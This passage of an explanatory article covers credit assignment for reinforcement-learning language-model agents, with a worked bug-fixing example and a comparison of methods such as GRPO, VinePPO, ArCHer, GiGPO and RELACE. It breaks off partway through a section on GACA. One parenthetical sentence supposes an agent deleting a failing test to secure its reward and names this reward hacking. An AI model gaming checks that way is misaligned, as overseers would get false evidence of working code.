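# Credit assignment for language-model agents, and how to measure progress without a verifier

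## What is credit assignment, and why is it hard for language-model agents?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each decision in a sequence contributed to the final result. It comes up wherever someone has to learn from results that arrive late. When a football team wins 1–0, the score does not show whether a substitution in the sixtieth minute helped or nearly lost the team the match. A coach can watch the recording and form an opinion, but a learning algorithm may receive only the score.

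Credit assignment is a problem in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and changes its behavior to collect more of it. The problem has become pressing for language-model agents, in which a large language model works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a terminal and reading what they return. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, separates the agent itself (the model and whatever turns its outputs into actions) from the harness, the surrounding software that runs the tools and feeds the results back. An agent may work for an hour and receive a single reward at the end, which the training algorithm has to convert into an adjustment for every step. One remedy is to score each step as it happens by how much progress it makes, but this requires some standard for the finished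 result, and for many tasks no program can check the result against one.

### Where the term comes from

Marvin Minsky described the credit-assignment problem under this name in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). His examples were playing chess or checkers and writing a computer program. Each has a definite criterion of success, but it applies only at the end, after a vast number of internal decisions. Minsky considered whether a machine that makes a million decisions on the way to a win could assign one-millionth of the credit to each. He thought this could work in special cases, where the parts being rewarded are sufficiently independent, but that machines with such independent parts would be correspondingly weak at solving problems.

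Minsky cited a failed experiment by a researcher named Friedberg, whose learning program generated random 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer and ran them. After each success, it made the individual instructions in the successful program more likely to reappear in the same places. Friedberg's program learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky attributed this slowness to credit assignment. A working program succeeds because groups of instructions do something together, so rewarding the instructions one at a time rewards the wrong units.

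Richard Sutton's doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), addressed how to assign credit to actions over time. His supervisor, Andrew Barto, later explained that this is difficult because actions have delayed as well as immediate consequences, so an evaluation generally reflects everything the system has done so far. To address this, they added a critic, a second component that learns to give useful feedback immediately, before the final result is known. Temporal credit assignment is distinct from structural credit assignment, which means determining how much each internal parameter of a neural network contributed.

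Researchers have not agreed on a formula for credit after sixty years of work. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) collected half a dozen later restatements of Minsky's question and found that they agree informally. Some work back from an outcome to the relevance of past decisions, while others work forward from an action to its influence on future rewards. The survey does not settle what credit should be. In practice, most researchers use the action value as a stand-in.

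### Six turns to fix a bug

Suppose an agent has to fix a program that fails one of its tests. In its first turn, it reads the error message. In the second, it opens the wrong file. In the third, it searches the project and finds the faulty function. It edits that function in the fourth turn, reruns the tests in the fifth, and writes a short report of its work in the sixth.

A trajectory is the full record of an attempt like this one, with every observation, action and result in order. A turn is one response from the model, including any tool call, together with the environment's reply. In turn 3, for example, the model might write two sentences of reasoning and a search command, and the environment might return a list of matching lines. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For example, after reading this error message,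 the policy might open the wrong file half the time and the right one the other half. Training shifts these probabilities.

When the agent has finished, a program runs the project's tests on the repaired code. That program is the verifier: a check that decides whether the end result is correct. Its verdict becomes the outcome reward, a score for the end result of the whole trajectory, in this case 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The agent's own test run in turn 5 is an action like any other and earns nothing by itself. (An agent that secured its 1 by deleting the failing test would be reward hacking, that is, raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure.)

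The value function, V(s), is the expected outcome from state s if a given policy continues from there. Because the outcome is either 1 or 0, V(s) is the probability of success. If the policy repairs this bug in half of its attempts, the value at the start is 0.50. The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected outcome if the agent takes action a in state s and the policy continues after that. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much the action raises or lowers the expected outcome.

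Suppose that at turn 2, attempts that open the wrong file succeed 40 percent of the time and attempts that open the right one succeed 60 percent. The policy is equally likely to open either file, so V = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.50, and opening the wrong file has an advantage of 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10. The other rows of the table apply the same definitions to invented numbers.

| Turn | Action | V before | Q | Advantage |
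|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads the error | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | opens the wrong file | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 3 | finds the faulty function | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| 4 | edits the function | 0.70 | 0.95 | +0.25 |
| 5 | reruns the tests | 0.95 | 1.00 | +0.05 |
| 6 | writes the report | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Reading the error has an advantage of zero, even though no repair could start without it. An advantage compares an action with what the policy would have done on average, and this policy almost always reads the error first, so the starting value of 0.50 already includes the benefit of doing so. The report also has an advantage of zero, because the code is already right by then and the report cannot change the verdict.

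The six advantages add up to +0.50, which is the outcome of 1 minus the starting value of 0.50. The sum is exact because the tools in this example always give the same reply to the same command. If the environment were random, some of the changes in value would come from chance rather than from any action. The numbers also hold only for the stated policy. A better policy would recover more easily from the wrong file, so the same mistake would lower the value by less.

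Nobody who trains an agent has this table, so V and Q have to be estimated. A process reward model (PRM) is one way to estimate something like them. It is a trained model that scores intermediate steps, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the end result. A good PRM would give turn 2 of the bug-fixing record a low score and turn 3 a high one. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) argues that research on PRMs and research on credit assignment are two perspectives on the same problem.

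### How one number trains every step

Most of the training methods in use descend from the policy gradient. In its simplest form, an algorithm named REINFORCE, it reads:

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · R(τ) ]

J is the expected outcome, which training tries to raise, and ∇J is the direction to move the model's parameters to raise it. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took at step t, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes that action more probable. R(τ) is the outcome reward of trajectory τ. The sum runs over the steps of an attempt, and E is an average over many attempts. After each attempt, training makes every action in it more probable, in proportion to the outcome reward.

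With rewards of 1 and 0, a failed attempt therefore changes nothing, and the successful repair makes all six of its turns more probable, including the one involving the wrong file. Implementers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average score, from R(τ), so that attempts scoring above the baseline make their actions more probable and attempts scoring below it make theirs less probable. A baseline that does not depend on the action reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction. But as Zhang points out, subtracting the mean return does not distinguish between actions within an attempt.

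Proximal policy optimization, the older standard method for training language models with rewards, does make such distinctions. It trains a separate network to estimate the value at each token (a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a model writes). That network is hard to train, because it must read thousands of tokens and return a reliable number. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, with rewards for correct answers to mathematical problems. The method runs a group of G attempts at the same task and compares each score with the average of the group:

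Âᵢ = R(τᵢ) − (1/G) Σⱼ R(τⱼ)

Every token in attempt i then receives the same credit, Âᵢ.

Suppose the agent attempts the bug four times and scores 1, 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting the average score of 0.5 gives credits of +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The six-turn repair was the first attempt, so all of its turns receive +0.5, whether the agent was opening the wrong file, finding the faulty function or writing the report. Now suppose that in the second attempt the agent opened the right file first and found the fault, but botched the edit. All of those turns receive −0.5. Based on these two attempts alone, the update makes the agent more likely to open the wrong file and less likely to open the right one. A normalization step often follows, but it rescales all the group's credits together, so it cannot separate one turn from another. If all four attempts had failed, the average and every credit would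 have been 0, and the policy would have learned no more from an attempt that came within one line of a repair than from one that never found the file.

Uniform credit is right on average, but it takes many attempts to estimate that average reliably. Of the attempts that open the wrong file after reading this error, 40% succeed and, with the baseline held at 0.5, receive +0.5. The other 60% receive −0.5. The average is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.10, which is exactly the advantage in the table. Because any single attempt receives either +0.5 or −0.5, it takes about a hundred attempts that pass through this same choice before the average is two standard errors from zero.

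### What length does to the signal

Uniform credit has worked well enough for training models that reason and then answer, where the whole trajectory is one response. Zhang puts the length of that response at about 500 tokens for grade-school arithmetic problems and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 averages roughly 23,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

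Agent trajectories run to between 10 and 100 or more turns and routinely total 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Zhang cites a setup built on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or about 2,000 tokens a turn. One wrong tool call at turn 3 can make such an attempt fail, and the dozens of sound actions that follow then receive the same penalty as the mistake.

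In the policy gradient, noise grows with the length of the trajectory. Each update is a sum with one term per action, and the same number, R(τ) minus the baseline, multiplies every term. Only a few terms concern actions that decided the outcome. The rest add noise that cancels out over many attempts but not within one. If the terms are of similar size and roughly independent, their variances add, so the update from a trajectory of T actions has about T times the variance of an update from a single action. Zhang estimates from this that with 100 turns and a reward of 1 or 0, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly a hundred times worse than with a single response.

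That figure comes from an order-of-magnitude argument, not a measurement. It also compares variances, and when the variance grows a hundredfold, the typical size of the noise, its standard deviation, grows only tenfold. But the variance determines how much training is needed, since averaging over n attempts divides the variance by n, and restoring the old precision therefore takes a hundred times as many attempts. The estimate is also rough because it treats a whole response as one action, though a reasoning model chooses thousands of tokens within a response. Counting tokens instead gives a similar ratio. Zhang's ranges are 1,000 to 10,000 tokens for reasoning and 100,000 to a million for agents, again a factor of about a hundred, although some of an agent's tokens are tool output that the policy never chose.

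The signal for each action also tends to shrink. Pignatelli and colleagues observe that as environments grow more complex, each action affects a vanishingly small part of the outcome. In the bug example, the advantages of the six turns add up to +0.50. In a successful 64-turn attempt that starts from the same value of 0.50, the advantages also add up to +0.50, so the average is less than 0.01 per turn. Uniform credit still gives each of those turns +0.5.

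There is some evidence that this hurts in practice. Zhang describes a failure that earlier experimenters named the "echo trap", in which agents trained with one credit for the whole episode settle into repetitive behavior, and attributes it to gradients too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones. That explanation is plausible, but the repetition alone doesn't establish it, since training can collapse for other reasons. Chen and colleagues see a wider pattern across the 1,547 papers in their survey, in which a single reward or pass-or-fail check becomes less informative as tasks lengthen, and researchers respond by creating signals for individual steps. One person sorted those papers, largely by keyword rules, so the pattern is more an interpretation of the field than a measurement of it. The tasks also keep getting longer. Measurements cited in the same survey show that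 the length of task a model can complete at a fixed level of reliability has grown roughly exponentially across recent generations of models.

### Hidden state, unequal actions and no way back

Agents also differ in how much of the state they can see. When a model solves a mathematical problem, it can see nearly everything that bears on the next token, because the state is the problem plus the text so far. An agent sees only what its tools have shown it. A software project may contain files that the agent never opened, or a leftover cache that makes a test fail for reasons unrelated to the bug. Two attempts with identical transcripts can therefore be in different states, and comparing them may credit an action with an outcome that the hidden state caused. Zhang constructs a case in which a log of text, actions and outcomes is equally consistent with an action having helped and with it having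 done harm, and no amount of further logging of the same kind would settle which. Of the 42 methods whose papers two researchers coded in full for Zhang, only 10 have a mechanism aimed at hidden state. The 42 were not a random sample, so the count is only weak evidence of where research effort has gone.

An agent's actions also differ in kind, from search commands to edits to closing reports, and neither their length nor their number tracks their importance. The command that finds the faulty function may take 40 tokens and the report 400. GRPO gives each token the same credit, so the report makes ten times as many contributions to the update as the command. Credit assignment has to identify the turn that mattered and then the tokens within it, because the search command may have worked only because of one well-chosen word.

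The most practical difference is that an agent's earlier states are harder to restore than a half-finished proof. The direct way to estimate the value of a state is to return to it, let the policy continue several times, and count the successes. For a proof, one can feed the text back to the model and sample new endings, though Zhang notes that even this is not an exact replay, since the model's internal state while generating may differ from its state after rereading the same text. For an agent, the text is only part of what has to be restored. Engineers can take a snapshot of a software project in an isolated container and restart from turn 3 as often as they like, but they must rerun the tools each time. They cannot unsend an email, and a live website will have changed by the second visit.

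## How is a final result divided among the steps that led to it?

If engineers can restore an agent's earlier states, they can measure a turn's value by comparing repeated attempts that start just before and just after it. Other methods replace those extra attempts with a trained network, comparisons between recorded attempts, or probabilities that the policy computes. All of these methods start from an outcome that a verifier has checked.

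A final score doesn't show a mistake that the agent later repairs, so opening the wrong file at turn 2 is a good test case. That step had an advantage of −0.10, but GRPO gave it +0.5.

### Finishing the task again from the middle

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, take a recorded attempt, stop at an intermediate state, and let the current policy finish the task K times from there. The average reward of these continuations is the estimated value of the state:

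V̂(sₜ) = (1/K) Σₖ R(ηₖ)

Here ηₖ is the k-th continuation. The credit for an action is the change in estimated value across it, plus any reward rₜ that arrives immediately:

Â(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

Suppose the agent searches for the faulty function in turn 3, and 3 of 10 continuations succeed from the state before that turn, while 7 of 10 succeed from the state after it. The turn's estimated advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, compared with a true advantage of +0.30 in the table. The gap is sampling error, which is large because with only ten continuations from each state, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2.

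An error of that size matters little at turn 3, where the search helped a great deal, but at turn 2 it can reverse the sign of the estimated credit. The true value falls from 0.50 to 0.40 at turn 2, yet with ten continuations from each state, the wrong file would appear to have helped about a quarter of the time. It would take about 200 continuations from each state for the difference to equal two standard errors.

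The noise disappears once the outcome is certain. After the code is right, every continuation succeeds, so the report at turn 6 gets exactly zero credit, whereas GRPO gives it +0.5. This should remove a lot of noise in practice, since Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in a mathematical solution barely change the chance of solving the problem.

The estimate is right on average for any K, and a larger K makes it less noisy. Kazemnejad and colleagues used nine continuations by default and computed one value per reasoning step, which all the tokens in the step share. They used the continuations only to estimate values, not for training. Each training iteration took up to twice as long as with proximal policy optimization (PPO) for a model with 7 billion parameters, and up to five times as long for one with 1.1 billion. Training still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds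 of the time PPO took for the larger model, and about a third for the smaller one.

Those experiments used school and competition mathematics, where continuations are short and need no tools. For an attempt of 64 turns, running nine continuations from the state before each turn means 576 continuations. If each one runs for as long as the rest of the original attempt did, together they take nearly 300 times as many turns as the original.

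The method also needs a state that engineers can restore. According to Zhang, such a comparison measures an action's effect when both branches start from the same restored state, including its hidden parts, and then share the same policy, verifier and sources of randomness. The measured effect also depends on the alternative chosen for comparison. Opening the wrong file lowers the expected result by 0.10 compared with the policy's average choice, and by 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 compared with opening the right file. Both figures are correct, so a paper that reports a step's "credit" must name the alternative for readers to know which figure it means.

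### Training a critic

A critic, such as PPO's value network, predicts the value of a state in a single run, which takes the place of all those continuations. The simplest way to train it is to show it states from finished attempts together with their final rewards. The alternative, temporal-difference learning, uses the critic's prediction for the next state to correct its prediction for the current one. The correction is proportional to the temporal-difference error:

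δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, nothing shrinks.

Suppose the critic initially predicts 0.5 for every state. The first successful attempt produces an error only at the final turn, where the critic predicted 0.5 and the reward is 1. Training then raises the prediction for the state before that turn. The next time an attempt reaches that state, the turn leading into it also produces an error. Over many attempts, these errors gradually spread back to the early turns.

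Once the critic is accurate, the error at turn 2 is 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10, which is the true advantage. But if the critic estimates the value after the wrong file as 0.55, the error is +0.05 in every attempt until the critic improves. Averaging over more attempts reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct this consistent mistake.

Generalized advantage estimation, which PPO typically uses, lets engineers choose how far to rely on the critic. It adds up the errors from turn t onward and gives later ones less weight:

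Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, a turn's credit includes only its own error. If λ = 1 and there is no discounting, the credit is R(τ) − V(sₜ), the final outcome minus the prediction before the action. With a perfect critic, the wrong file gets a credit of −0.10 at λ = 0, +0.12 at λ = 0.5, +0.45 at λ = 0.95 and +0.50 at λ = 1. A high λ therefore brings back most of the problem with uniform credit in this attempt, because the mistake gets credit for the later recovery. Over many attempts, the mistake's average credit is still −0.10, because a perfect critic's later errors average to zero.

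Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPA-RL* that this kind of training cannot carry a delayed reward back over many steps. On their account, the temporal-difference errors are close to zero until the end of the attempt, so an early action receives only the final error multiplied by a high power of γλ. With a critic stuck at 0.5 and γλ = 0.95, turn 2 of a successful 64-turn attempt would receive about 0.02. This holds for a critic that predicts the same value everywhere, but the drop at turn 2 shows up immediately in an accurate critic's predictions, however long the attempt goes on.

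So the objection depends on how accurate critics are. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that, for most of training, PPO's critic was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps in a mathematical solution.

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, make the critic's job easier by treating each turn as a single action. The outcome of a 64-turn attempt then has to travel back over 64 steps, rather than over every token the agent wrote. They train two language models at this level, one for Q and one for V, by reducing two squared errors:

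[ Q(s,a) − r − γV(s′) ]²  and  [ V(s) − Q(s,a) ]²

Here s′ is the state after the turn. Training on the left-hand error makes Q agree with the reward plus the value of the next state. Training on the right-hand error makes V the average of Q over the current policy's actions. The advantage Q − V serves as the reward at the end of the turn, and an ordinary policy gradient trains the turn's tokens. With accurate critics, every token of turn 2 receives −0.10.

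ArCHer can optionally assign credit to individual tokens within a turn. Another network predicts the turn's advantage from the tokens written so far, and the update for each token subtracts the prediction made just before it. Once the agent has written the name of the wrong file, that network can already predict the turn's advantage of −0.10, so the subtraction leaves zero for the tokens that follow.

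ArCHer requires two extra language models, along with slowly updated copies that keep the training targets stable. In return, the critics can learn from stored attempts by earlier versions of the policy, which matters when each attempt ties up a website or a human user. Zhou and colleagues report that, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, ArCHer needs about a hundredth as many interactions with the environment as methods that learn only from fresh attempts. This figure does not measure computing time. ArCHer does not need to restore states or encounter the same state twice, but its critics have to predict well for states they have never seen.

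### Comparing attempts that pass through the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, do without both extra attempts and critics. They noticed that attempts at the same task keep passing through the same states, often because the agent goes in circles and returns to a web page or a room it has already visited. Their method, GiGPO, searches a group of recorded attempts for these repeats and compares what followed each visit:

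A(aₜ) = [ R(τ) − average over all attempts ] + ω [ Rₜ − average over visits to the same state ]

The left term is GRPO's credit, and the right is a local correction. Rₜ is the discounted reward from turn t onward, so an attempt that succeeds at turn T has Rₜ = γ^(T−t). The weight ω sets the strength of the correction, and Feng and colleagues left it at 1. They also tested a version that divides each term by its group's standard deviation, but the examples here omit that division.

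Suppose the agent attempts the bug ten times. In every attempt, it reads the same error message and arrives at the same state. It then opens the wrong file in five attempts, two of which succeed, and the right file in the other five, three of which succeed. All ten attempts belong to the local group at turn 2, so without discounting, the local average is the same 0.5 that GRPO uses. Opening the wrong file in a successful attempt therefore earns +0.5 from each term, for a total of +1.0.

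The local term is more useful later in an attempt. Attempts that reach a correct edit nearly always succeed, so the average there is about 0.95, and rerunning the tests earns a local +0.05. The group average effectively estimates V(s) without a network. But GiGPO compares it with the attempt's own final result instead of the value of the next state, as a critic with λ = 1 does. *PGPO* (2026) points out the same limitation, that the step credit still comes from the return of the step's own trajectory.

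Feng and colleagues use discounting to handle mistakes that an agent later corrects. In their illustration, a shopping agent picks the wrong item from a page of search results, goes back, and picks the right one. In a second attempt, it goes to the next page of results instead and fails. All three choices start from the same page. The method ranks the right item first, the wrong item second and the next page last. The wrong item ranks below the right one because it was further from the reward. In the bug example with γ = 0.95, opening the wrong file in a six-turn success earns a return of 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81, while a direct repair that finishes in five turns earns 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 from the same state. Both returns are far above the average. Discounting thus penalizes opening the wrong file for the time it took, and would penalize a sensible extra check just as much.

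The comparisons added only 0.54 seconds to training iterations of about 363 seconds, or roughly 0.15 percent. (The paper gives less than 0.002 percent, apparently because a fraction was written as a percentage.) Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO had a success rate of 86.1 percent on ALFWorld, compared with 72.8 percent for GRPO, and 67.4 percent on WebShop, compared with 56.8 percent for GRPO.

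ALFWorld suits GiGPO well because fewer than 35 percent of the state groups there contained only one visit. When no state repeats, the local term is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO.

Someone also has to decide when two states count as the same. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this decision as a function that takes two states and returns whether they are equivalent. The implementation in *PGPO* requires the text of the current observation to match exactly. For an agent in a terminal, a timestamp in the output would prevent a match. Looser matching finds more repeats, but it can group states that differ in important ways.

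Two attempts can reach exactly the same state with different histories. Both may have reached the faulty function, for example, while one still has the contents of the wrong file in its prompt. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the credits from GRPO and GiGPO with credits from groups whose histories also matched. Both methods deviated from this standard, and GRPO deviated more. However, the fully matched groups are too rare and small to use alone.

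He and colleagues instead compute credit in several nested groups. One contains all visits to the current state, the next contains the visits that also share the previous state, and so on up to K previous states. The final credit is a weighted average:

A = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ, with wₖ = (k+1)^α / Σⱼ (j+1)^α

With α = 1 and up to two previous states, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the closest matches count most. Assuming that sharing more history never increases bias, He et al. prove that the bias of the average lies between the biases of the loosest and strictest groups. The extra groups make no difference at turn 2, which every attempt reaches by the same route, but they matter at turn 4, which some attempts reach by way of the wrong file.

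Two other methods address the noise that remains after the local comparison. *AdaStep* (2026) gives the local term less weight in states where the choice of action explains little of the variation in results. Before turn 2, the outcome has a variance of 0.25. The choice of file accounts for only 4 percent of that variance (0.01), so *AdaStep* would give the local term little weight.

*SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from GRPO's credits and averages them over steps that several attempts share. Two steps count as shared if they have the same starting state, action and resulting state. In the ten attempts above, the wrong-file turn appears in two successes and three failures, so its averaged credit is (2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5)/5 = −0.10. This is the correct advantage, and the turn receives it even in the successful attempt. The search that rescued that attempt keeps its +0.5 if no other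 attempt shares that step.

Averaging credit across the five turns helps less than it appears to. If the turns contained the same tokens after the same prompt, their separate credits would already add up to the same total update, and averaging them would change almost nothing. Any benefit must come mainly from turns that count as the same step but differ in wording or earlier history. For AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps whose states are free text, Li and colleagues matched steps by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. More steps then count as shared, but the averages also depend on how well the embeddings capture what matters.

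### Splitting a prediction of the outcome

RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces the late reward with earlier ones. It trains a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, to predict the final return of an attempt. Each step then earns the amount by which it changed the prediction:

cₜ = g(τ₁:ₜ) − g(τ₁:ₜ₋₁)

Here g(τ₁:ₜ) is the network's prediction after the first t steps. The change in this prediction at each step is the reward used to train the policy. If the prediction falls from 0.50 to 0.40 when the agent opens the wrong file, that step's reward is −0.10. The calculation resembles a temporal-difference error, but the network learns by ordinary prediction from finished attempts. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate predictions cancel, so the rewards add up to the last prediction minus the first.

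SPA-RL keeps the idea of splitting the return but drops the successive predictions. Wang and colleagues first train an agent to imitate expert demonstrations and then have it attempt each task many times. On these attempts they train a second language model, the progress estimator, which outputs a score ĉₜ for every step. The only requirement is that the scores add up to the final reward:

minimize ( Σₜ ĉₜ − R(τ) )²

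They then train the agent with PPO, giving it a reward of αĉₜ + βgₜ at each step. The grounding signal gₜ is 1 if the environment could execute the action and 0 if it could not, and the experimenters choose the weights α and β.

Different sets of step scores can add up to the same total. For the successful repair, six scores of 1/6 add up to 1, much like the equal shares that Minsky considered for his million decisions, but so do five zeros followed by a 1. Fitting many attempts with the same network rules out some of these solutions. If attempts that open the wrong file fail more often, a lower score for that action can help the network fit the totals. But the network can also use the test results from turn 5, which are in the history, to put the whole reward on turn 6. The scores would then match the total exactly, and every earlier turn would get no credit.

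Even an estimator that had learned the true advantages could not output them unchanged, because they add up to +0.50 and the scores must add up to 1. It must also distribute the remaining 0.50, the agent's initial chance of success, among the turns. Spreading this evenly over six turns would raise the score for opening the wrong file from −0.10 to about −0.02. That action also receives the full grounding signal, because it is a valid command. PPO's critic should remove most of these additions, because it subtracts the reward already expected under the policy.

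In Wang and colleagues' own runs of all three methods, SPA-RL succeeded on 79.1 percent of ALFWorld tasks from outside the training set, compared with 73.9 percent for PPO and 75.4 percent for ArCHer. When they removed the progress scores and kept the grounding signal, SPA-RL's success rate fell to 77.6 percent. On the benchmark's standard set of 134 unseen tasks, that is a difference of two tasks, so it is only weak evidence that the progress scores are useful.

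SPA-RL needs an extra language model and a large batch of exploratory attempts before training begins. It does not require engineers to restore a state, or the same state to appear twice.

### Working back from the outcome

Suppose an engineer looks only at the five successful repairs among the ten attempts. In two of them, the policy opened the wrong file. The policy opens that file half the time, so if the choice made no difference, half of the successes should include it. Only 40 percent do, which suggests that opening it lowers the chance of success.

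Harutyunyan and colleagues turned this reasoning into a method in 2019 and called it hindsight credit assignment. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, give its central identity:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[ Σₖ γᵏ · h(a | s, Sₖ) / π(a | s) · rₖ ]

The term h(a | s, Sₖ) is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given the state Sₖ that it reached k steps later. The average runs over everything the policy might do from s. When the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, and nothing is discounted, the identity reduces to:

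Q(s,a) = V(s) · h(a | s, success) / π(a | s)

For the wrong file, this gives 0.50 × 0.40/0.50 = 0.40, which matches the action value in the table. Subtracting V gives the advantage, −0.10.

The catch is that nobody knows h for a language-model agent, so the newer methods ask the policy for a substitute. RELACE waits until an attempt has ended and adds its final observation to the prompt of each earlier turn. The policy then computes how probable the action it took would be with this extra information, and how probable it was without it. Chakrabarti and Indurthi take a geometric mean over the tokens of each action, so that a 400-token report does not look less likely than a 40-token command merely because it is longer. They divide the informed probability by the original one, divide that ratio by its average over the attempt, and cap extreme values. The resulting weight ρₜ multiplies the discounted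 outcome:

Qₜ = ρₜ γ^(T−t) R(τ)

RELACE then smooths this quantity over neighboring turns and compares it with its values at other visits to the same state. GiGPO makes the same comparison using the plain return.

HCAPO, an earlier method by Tan and colleagues (2026), also uses knowledge of the outcome to score actions. According to Chakrabarti and Indurthi, its theory uses the ratio, but its practical version instead divides the informed probability by its average over the attempt, which favors routine actions. For example, reading the error message is nearly certain with or without knowledge of the outcome, so it would score highly even though it made no difference.

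In a test on WebShop, weighting by the informed probability alone gave a success rate of 75.8 percent and using the ratio gave 79.4 percent, compared with 73.8 percent for GiGPO. Chakrabarti and Indurthi took the other methods' results in their main comparison from earlier papers, and those results vary a great deal between papers. They quote 71.4 percent for GRPO on WebShop, whereas Feng and colleagues measured 56.8 percent with the same base model. GiGPO's lead over GRPO is 10.6 points in Feng and colleagues' results but 2.5 points in Chakrabarti and Indurthi's table, so a lead of a few points in such a table is weak evidence that one way of assigning credit is better than another.

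If the policy's substitute for h were exact, the wrong file would have a ratio of 0.8, and its share of the outcome would shrink accordingly. RELACE still cannot give it negative credit in the successful attempt, because it follows HCAPO in setting any negative local credit in a successful attempt to zero before adding the local credit to GRPO's credit. Chakrabarti and Indurthi do this to protect good actions from noisy comparisons, but it also means that the wrong file keeps at least its +0.5.

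Only the comparison with other visits to the same state can show which turn of a failed attempt was to blame. Hindsight cannot, because a failed attempt has an outcome of 0, and multiplying 0 by a weight leaves 0.

The extra computation is moderate because the policy only scores text that already exists. A larger concern is that the substitute may not measure credit at all. If the final screen names the repaired function, a command containing that name looks more likely in retrospect, whether or not the command helped. Chakrabarti and Indurthi accept this limit and describe their scores as measures of retrospective relevance, not causal contribution.

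### When states cannot be restored and never repeat

An agent that answers customers by email cannot return to an earlier state, and it will rarely encounter the same conversation twice. The table shows which methods it can still use. The credits in the table are for opening the wrong file in the successful attempt, calculated without discounting and before dividing by a standard deviation.

| Method | Credit for the wrong file | Main extra cost | Needs restored states | Needs repeated states |
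|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | −0.10 on average, with a wide error | several continuations per turn | yes | no |
| Critic with generalized advantage estimation | −0.10 to +0.50, depending on λ, if the critic is exact | one network | no | no |
| ArCHer | −0.10 if the critics are exact | two language models and their copies | no | no |
| GiGPO | +1.0 | almost none | no | yes |
| Hierarchy-of-Groups | +0.5 | almost none | no | yes |
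| RUDDER | −0.10 if the predictions are exact | one network | no | no |
| SPA-RL | depends on how the estimator splits the total | one language model and exploratory attempts | no | no |
| HCAPO | +0.5 or more | scoring each action again | no | no |
| RELACE | +0.5 or more | scoring each action with and without the outcome | no | yes |

RELACE gives no local credit to a state that appears only once. Chakrabarti and Indurthi list its comparison of repeated states among the features that set it apart from HCAPO.

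For the email agent, that leaves critics, methods that split a predicted return, and hindsight scores that do not depend on matched states. All of them rely on a model's predictions. Zhang classes critics and ratios of policy probabilities as proxies until someone has checked them against continuations or controlled changes of action. Engineers cannot run that check on the email agent itself. They could run it in a simulated inbox, but they would have to assume the critic is about as accurate with real customers.

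Records of past attempts can still support a valid comparison if they meet two conditions that Zhang takes from causal inference. Nothing missing from the recorded state may influence both the choice of action and the outcome, and the policy must have had some chance of taking either action. An agent's own records can come close to meeting the first condition. The policy samples its actions with probabilities that depend only on its prompt, so if engineers save the whole prompt, a hidden fact about the customer can have influenced the choice only through what the prompt contains. By contrast, in the case where Zhang shows that credit cannot be determined, the action depends on a hidden variable that the log leaves out.

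A 50,000-token prompt to the email agent will probably never occur again, so no one can count how often each reply to it led to a good result. A critic therefore has to combine results from prompts that are only similar. If it treats two different situations as alike, the resulting error affects the training update in the same way as a real difference between actions.

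## Does finer credit help, and can it be checked?

Agents trained with finer credit usually succeed more often than agents trained with GRPO, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. But the compared runs often differ in other ways, such as training length, so it is hard to tell how much of the lead comes from the credit itself. A higher success rate also doesn't show that each turn received the credit it deserved.

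### What recent methods gained

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which mixes GRPO's credit for the whole attempt with GiGPO's comparison of attempts that pass through the same state:

A = (1 − λ) · A(whole attempt) + λ · A(same state), with λ = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1)

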